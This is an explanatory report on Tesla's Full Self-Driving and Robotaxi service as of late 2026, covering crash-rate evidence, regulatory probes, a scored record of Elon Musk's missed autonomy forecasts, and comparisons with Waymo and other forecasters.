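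Waymo is far ahead nationally. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, according to Fortune (2026), and by October it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 major cities. By the end of June it had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, about 27 times Tesla's December total. Tesla has the advantage of making its own cars, and it makes them cheaply. It is taking orders for the Cybercab at $29,990, while Waymo's newer vehicles cost around $70,000 each.

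### Is it safe?

How FSD performs in a customer's car with a human supervisor is a separate question from how a driverless Robotaxi performs without one, but people often answer one with evidence about the other.

Tesla's best comparison for supervised FSD is with its own cars. *Article 39* compares collisions per mile in North America for Teslas with FSD on and Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic braking active. With FSD on, major collisions were 69 percent less frequent on arterial roads, 50 percent less frequent on urban collector roads and 40 percent less frequent on local streets. The cars are similar and their sensors record crashes in the same way, which avoids many of the usual problems with comparing crash rates.

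The biggest problem with Tesla's comparison is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Someone may switch it on for a clear afternoon commute and drive manually through a snowstorm. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and it describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. Even a perfect comparison would measure the software and an attentive human together, so it couldn't show how the software would perform without one.

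Tesla's better-known comparison, with the average American driver, is much weaker evidence. At the December meeting the company said that cars using FSD had major collisions at one-ninth of the US average rate and minor ones at one-seventh, according to another Chinese report, 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Tesla says it estimates the average for major collisions from federal mileage figures and a sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It had no matching national figure for minor collisions, so it applied the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas to the whole country. The "US average" for minor collisions is therefore partly based on Tesla drivers. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features.

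Robotaxi's early crash record looked bad. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and Tesla reported nine between July and November 2025, over about 500,000 miles, according to Carscoops. By mid-February 2026 the count was 14 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles (EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026)). Human drivers, the usual comparison, have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the robotaxis' crash rate was about nine times as high.

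That ratio is too harsh, because the robotaxi count can include scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. Electrek gives a fairer human figure of about one crash per 200,000 miles, which includes unreported crashes and cuts the gap to three or four times. With only 14 robotaxi crashes, a reasonable statistical range for the true rate is about one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The cars in Electrek's comparison also had safety monitors, whose job was to prevent crashes. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the human estimate counts similarly minor bumps. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, whom Fortune quoted in February, thought it was still unknown whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver.

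Tesla's later figures are better. Its Robotaxi safety report covers 22 January to 18 October 2026 and lists no injuries caused, no airbags deployed and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, according to 新浪汽车. Most of the 10 million miles were driven after that period, so the report covers only about 2 to 3.3 million of them.

Waymo reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, or 82 percent fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles in the places where it operates. That implies a human rate of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Tesla's distance would have had roughly 8 to 13, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Tesla's count of zero. Slow, selected routes could still explain much of it. Waymo's human rate also counts crashes regardless of fault, while Tesla may count only injuries that it considers its taxis to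 have caused. The record is encouraging about serious crashes and is compatible with the earlier reports of frequent small ones.

Waymo's evidence also comes from the company itself, but there is much more of it. Besides the drop in injury crashes, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Tesla would need data from many more miles to draw useful conclusions about such rare outcomes.

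In October 2026, NHTSA was investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility and allegations that robotaxis exceed reduced speed limits in school zones. Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and on 3 September NHTSA had begun auditing how Tesla certified a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, including how often Tesla had treated a safety standard as not applying. A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer under oath.

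### The forecasts of 2024 to 2026

In January 2026 Musk called self-driving "essentially a solved problem", having called it "basically solved" in June 2016. This time some cars were driving without anyone on board, and the forecasts shifted to how quickly such cars would spread.

| Date | Forecast | Due | State at the deadline, or on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | End of 2025 | Taxis in Austin and the Bay Area, with employees on board |
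| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving autonomously in the second half of 2026 | End of 2026 | Fewer than 2,000 registered in Texas, plus a small Florida fleet |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with employees on board |
| November 2025 | Cybercab production starts in the second quarter of 2026 | June 2026 | Met: production began in April |
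| January 2026 | Seven more Robotaxi areas in the first half of the year | June 2026 | Two more by the deadline; the seventh opened on 9 November |
| January 2026 | Driverless Teslas in a quarter to half of the United States | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in two states |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works "everywhere on Earth" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

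The two large forecasts for the end of 2026 are a few weeks from their deadline, and neither is close to being met. The eight metropolitan areas contain about a tenth of the US population, even counting people who live outside the zones. Reaching "millions" of cars would require turning on unsupervised driving in customers' existing cars, which Tesla has now postponed until 2027.

The 2027 plan also falls short of the FSD that Tesla has been selling since 2016, as a car that would take its owner anywhere. When shareholders asked when customers' cars would get unsupervised FSD, Elluswamy answered on the October earnings call that it would be the second quarter of 2027, and he described owners adding their cars to the Robotaxi fleet. As Lambert pointed out, a car in that fleet would drive itself only where Robotaxi operates.

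On 3 December Musk went much further, telling shareholders he was 99 percent confident that Tesla's unsupervised system would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, notes that this was a personal forecast, not company guidance, and that each country would still have to permit driverless cars. "Work" could also mean only that the software is capable of driving everywhere, which would be hard for anyone outside Tesla to check. Musk was much more cautious minutes later, when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab. He said that letting owners recover stuck cars remotely could be dangerous, and added, "We have to be careful about the expansion."

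## Scoring the forecasts and explaining why they missed

In December 2026, Musk predicted worldwide unsupervised driving in about twelve months. In November 2018, January 2021 and October 2024, he had also predicted full autonomy in about a year.

Hudson Labs scores Musk's predictions by a strict rule: a prediction counts as met only if it came true by its deadline, so late delivery is a miss. By that rule, eleven of his autonomy forecasts come out like this:

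| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Months ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | December 2017 | 24 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Hands-off drive from Los Angeles to New York | December 2017 | 14 | Missed |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving | December 2019 | 13 | Missed |
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis | December 2020 | 20 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 | December 2020 | 5 | Missed |
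| January 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | December 2021 | 11 | Missed |
| April 2022 | Cameras and networks as capable as a human | December 2022 | 8 | Missed |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | December 2023 | 5 | Missed; first public Level 4 rides in January 2026 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised FSD in Texas and California | December 2025 | 14 | Missed; some Texas taxis went driverless three weeks later |
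| January 2025 | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin | June 2025 | 5 | Missed; the service opened on time with safety monitors |
| June 2025 | First car to drive itself from factory to customer | 28 June 2025 | Under 1 | Met, a day early |

Leaving out the factory delivery, Musk's deadlines were between five months and two years away, typically about a year. For a decade, that distance neither shrank towards zero, as it would have if he had been closing in on a fixed date, nor grew, as it would have if he had been learning from his misses. (His October 2014 forecast that people would sleep in their cars by 2023 was a rare long one, and it missed too.) Part of the pattern comes from his habit of naming the end of a calendar year, as he did for nine of the eleven deadlines, so the distance depends largely on the month in which somebody asked him.

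Musk did much better at forecasting things Tesla had nearly finished. He gave eight days' notice of the first FSD Beta release and got the day right. In June 2025 he also met his forecast for a delivery by an empty car, which was a single Model Y trip of about 30 minutes (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025 he said Robotaxi should have no safety driver by the end of the year, and the first public rides without one came on 22 January 2026.

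### A million robotaxis

The April 2019 forecast is the easiest to check because it contains a number. On 4 December 2026, almost six years after the deadline, Tesla had 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas, or about one for every 500 that Musk had forecast. Including Tesla's small Florida fleet would hardly change that ratio.

The number of Cybercabs in service may be much lower than the number registered. By late November, riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 then registered in Texas (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders won't have spotted every working car, so 518 is a minimum.

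When Musk forecast a million taxis within twenty months, he was counting customers' cars, which he expected a software update to turn into taxis. Tesla went on to sell nearly 500,000 cars in 2020 and more than 900,000 in 2021, but it lacked the software. HW3, the computer in those cars, also turned out to be inadequate.

Tesla is now building Cybercabs, its robotaxis. It plans a new plant near Berlin that could make up to a million a year, starting in 2029, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

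### Cars and factories

Musk may be optimistic about everything, not only self-driving. The first 47 predictions on Hudson Labs' list, which run from February 2019 to January 2022, allow a rough test of this because most of them are about other subjects.

Eleven of the 47 forecasts are about autonomy or robotaxis, and only the one about FSD Beta's release date came true. The other 36 cover subjects such as factories, new models, batteries and sales. Seven of those came true, 26 missed, two aren't due yet and one can't be checked. Musk therefore met 9 percent of his autonomy forecasts and 21 percent of the others that can be scored. With so few cases, that gap is too small to mean much, and one more success on autonomy would nearly have closed it. The list also counts revised forecasts separately, so a single late battery event produced three misses.

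The two groups differ far more in how long the delays were. Of the 26 missed forecasts that were not about autonomy, 12 came true later, and 11 of those were no more than about a year late. The exception was the Cybertruck, which was two years late. Tesla missed its target of more than 500,000 deliveries in 2020 by 450 cars. Hudson Labs gives a later fulfilment date for only one of the ten missed autonomy forecasts, the forecast of robotaxis in at least one market in 2021. That date is June 2025, and those first taxis had safety monitors.

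Musk's general optimism can therefore explain why he missed so many deadlines, but not why his autonomy forecasts missed by years while his factories usually opened a few months late.

### How far there was to go

Suppose a car needs human help every 100 miles, and must fail no more than once in a million miles before people can safely stop watching it. It has to become 10,000 times as reliable. If its engineers make it five times as reliable every year, that takes ln(10,000) / ln(5) years, or about 5.7. If they double its reliability each year, it takes more than 13 years.

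A fivefold improvement each year is very fast. At that pace, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would go from taking over a couple of times a week to about once a year after three years, and might well conclude that the car could drive itself. The car would still need to become 80 times as reliable, which would take nearly three more years at the same pace.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, described this in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called it "a march of nines", in which getting from 90 to 99 percent takes as much work as getting from 99 to 99.9, and so on. He thought that his team had got through two or three nines in five years. At that rate, going from 100 miles between failures to a million, which takes four nines, would take seven to ten years, much longer than forecasts of "next year" allowed. This is only a rough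 estimate, because Karpathy was speaking loosely and didn't define what the percentages measured.

Karpathy also explained why people kept expecting self-driving cars sooner. In about 2014 he rode in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. But a good demonstration shows only that a car can complete the trip once, and is almost no evidence of how often it would fail in a million miles. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, almost 30 years before Karpathy's ride.

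In July 2025 Fortune cited crowd-sourced records in which the latest version of FSD averaged about 340 miles between critical disengagements, where the driver has to take over for safety. If that distance grew fivefold each year, it would reach a million miles in mid-2030.

Tesla may be improving faster than that. Electrek estimates that version 15 drives 50,000 miles between critical interventions. If that is right, only a 20-fold gap remains, and a fivefold yearly gain would close it in under two years. FSD would also have become roughly 150 times as reliable in 16 months, far faster than the pace Karpathy described. The estimate rests on Tesla's own 25-fold figure, so it deserves a lot of caution. Still, Musk's 2027 dates look less far-fetched than his earlier ones did, at least for the technology.

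Tesla also has to find out whether the car is safe enough, and that takes more driving than most people would guess. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without a fatal failure. The probability that it drives n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To have confidence C that the car is at least as reliable as R, it must therefore complete

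n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, which makes R 0.9999999891. For 95 percent confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years, and that assumes that nobody dies. Showing that a car's death rate was 20 percent lower than the human rate would take about 11 billion miles.

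By December 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven about 10 million miles without a supervisor on board. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the formula would only give an upper limit of about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate. Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to rule out an injury rate higher than the human one.

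The distance a company would have to drive to get statistical proof about deaths doesn't explain the missed deadlines. No company could drive that far before launching, so Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, other kinds of testing and limited pilot services. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin without that proof, so it could have opened one without it in 2020 if the software had been good enough.

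### Were miles the missing ingredient?

Musk has often described the remaining problem as a shortage of miles. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected worldwide regulatory approval to require about 6 billion miles. Tesla's fleet was then recording just over 3 million miles a day and would have reached that total in early 2022 at the same pace, though the fleet was growing. A month earlier, Musk had forecast complete autonomy within two years and expected regulatory approval to take at least another year. He was still using the 6 billion figure during the FSD Beta, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk still estimates 6 billion Tesla FSD miles*.

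In January 2026, days after the latest deadline passed, Musk said that Tesla needed roughly 10 billion miles of data for safe unsupervised driving. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treated this as a retreat from the earlier number. That's a little unfair, since the earlier figure was for persuading regulators and the new one was for training the software, but the timing of the new requirement was convenient for Musk.

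The new threshold was easy to test. FSD users drove 6 million miles in 2021, 670 million in 2023 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Briefly's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). The running total passed 6 billion around autumn 2025. It reached 10 billion in May 2026, when customers were adding 29 million miles a day, Electrek reported. At that pace, the total would have reached about 16 billion by early December, when customers still had to watch the road.

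Tesla took the employees out of some Austin taxis in January, when it had logged fewer than 8 billion miles, so it did not need 10 billion to begin driverless service. Waymo runs a much larger driverless service after 270 million driverless miles, though it also uses lidar and detailed maps. Miles clearly matter for finding rare events, but most of them come from ordinary commutes that resemble millions of earlier ones, so the total can rise steeply while the supply of new and useful examples grows much more slowly.

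Because a human was supervising, customers' miles are no substitute for the ones in the RAND calculation either.

### Hardware, regulators and money

Tesla's belief that it had already installed the right hardware made short deadlines easier to imagine. *Master Plan, Part Deux* promised that every Tesla would have the hardware for full self-driving, with enough backup to keep driving safely if any part broke. Musk did warn that refining the software would take much longer than fitting the equipment. But Tesla considered the hardware finished, so a customer's car seemed to need only a software update to become driverless, and an update can arrive overnight. Tesla was wrong about the computer it installed in 2016 and later about HW3. Those errors explain only part of the delay, because cars with the newer HW4 also still need a supervisor.

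The misses were harder to see because Musk and Tesla kept changing what they forecast. In 2016 Musk forecast that a Tesla would drive itself across the country. In 2019 he forecast "feature complete" software, whether or not it was reliable. Tesla now forecasts autonomy in customers' cars for the second quarter of 2027, but only inside Robotaxi's zones. A company that keeps changing its goal can report progress every year without admitting that it missed, though the narrower goals are also more realistic.

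Regulation wasn't the main reason Musk's forecasts of 2016 to 2025 missed, though he often included a warning about it. In April 2020 he called regulators' approval "the big unknown" for robotaxis that year. But Texas, where Tesla later opened Robotaxi, has allowed driverless cars since 2017. If regulators had been the main obstacle, Tesla could have run a driverless service there years before it did. Regulation does affect where Tesla operates now, most obviously in California.

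Tesla had a large financial interest in promising autonomy soon. At even $5,000 a car, the roughly 400,000 cars that had the software in mid-2023 would have brought in $2 billion, though this is a rough figure because some owners paid by the month. Buyers will pay today for a feature due next year, but probably not for one due in 2026. The share price mattered more than these sales. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving would decide whether Tesla was worth a lot of money or almost nothing.

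None of this shows that Musk disbelieved his own dates. His forecasts for solar roofs and batteries were also wrong, and he promised FSD buyers free new computers. But by March 2021 Tesla engineers were telling California officials that his claims did not match what they had built, so he had access to better information than he gave the public. Money probably explains why he kept forecasting after so many misses better than it explains why he was wrong in 2015.

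Courts have done little to discourage Musk's forecasts. Investors sued in February 2023, alleging that his statements about autonomy were securities fraud. In September 2024 a judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague for investors to rely on. The judge left the investors free to try again.

On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains that the court found no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement about hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false. California's Department of Motor Vehicles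 had more success with a complaint about the product names. In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive.

### Other people's forecasts

Like Musk, Ford and General Motors missed their deadlines for driverless cars. In 2016 Ford promised to have a driverless car with no steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, and General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in 2019. Ford later shut down its self-driving venture, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Apple abandoned its car.

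Even Waymo fell far short of its early plans. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but seven years later it had about 2,000 cars in commercial service. Most of the industry, like Musk, was wrong by years in 2016. Musk stands out because he kept naming dates a year away after his rivals had stopped, and because Tesla was charging customers for the autonomy he forecast.

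Musk's defence is that he is "pathologically optimistic" but delivers in the end, "which is the important thing", according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025). This is about half true. The Cybertruck arrived, but the new Roadster, due in 2020, was still pending when Reuters compiled its list in April 2025, and Tesla had scrapped plans for a $25,000 car. Lateness also harms customers. Someone who paid for Full Self-Driving in 2019 bought it for a car that is now seven years old, with a computer that can't run it unsupervised.

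He has a better case on the technology. Since January 2026, Tesla has been carrying the public in driverless cars that rely on cameras alone, which many critics thought would never be enough. Karpathy, despite his emphasis on nines of reliability, told Patel that Tesla had taken "the more scalable strategy" and that he expected the industry to end up looking more like Tesla than Waymo.

Sceptics who published dates have also missed. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was doing that in San Francisco by 2024. By the rule applied to Musk, Brooks's date was about eight years too late, unless the remote staff who help stuck cars disqualify the service.

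The AI researcher Paul Christiano was closer than Musk. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He later made about a dozen similar bets, and lost them. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, so it took about 1.4 times as long as he had allowed. In December 2015 Musk forecast complete autonomy within two years, but Tesla took five times that long to offer even its first driverless rides, in part of Austin.
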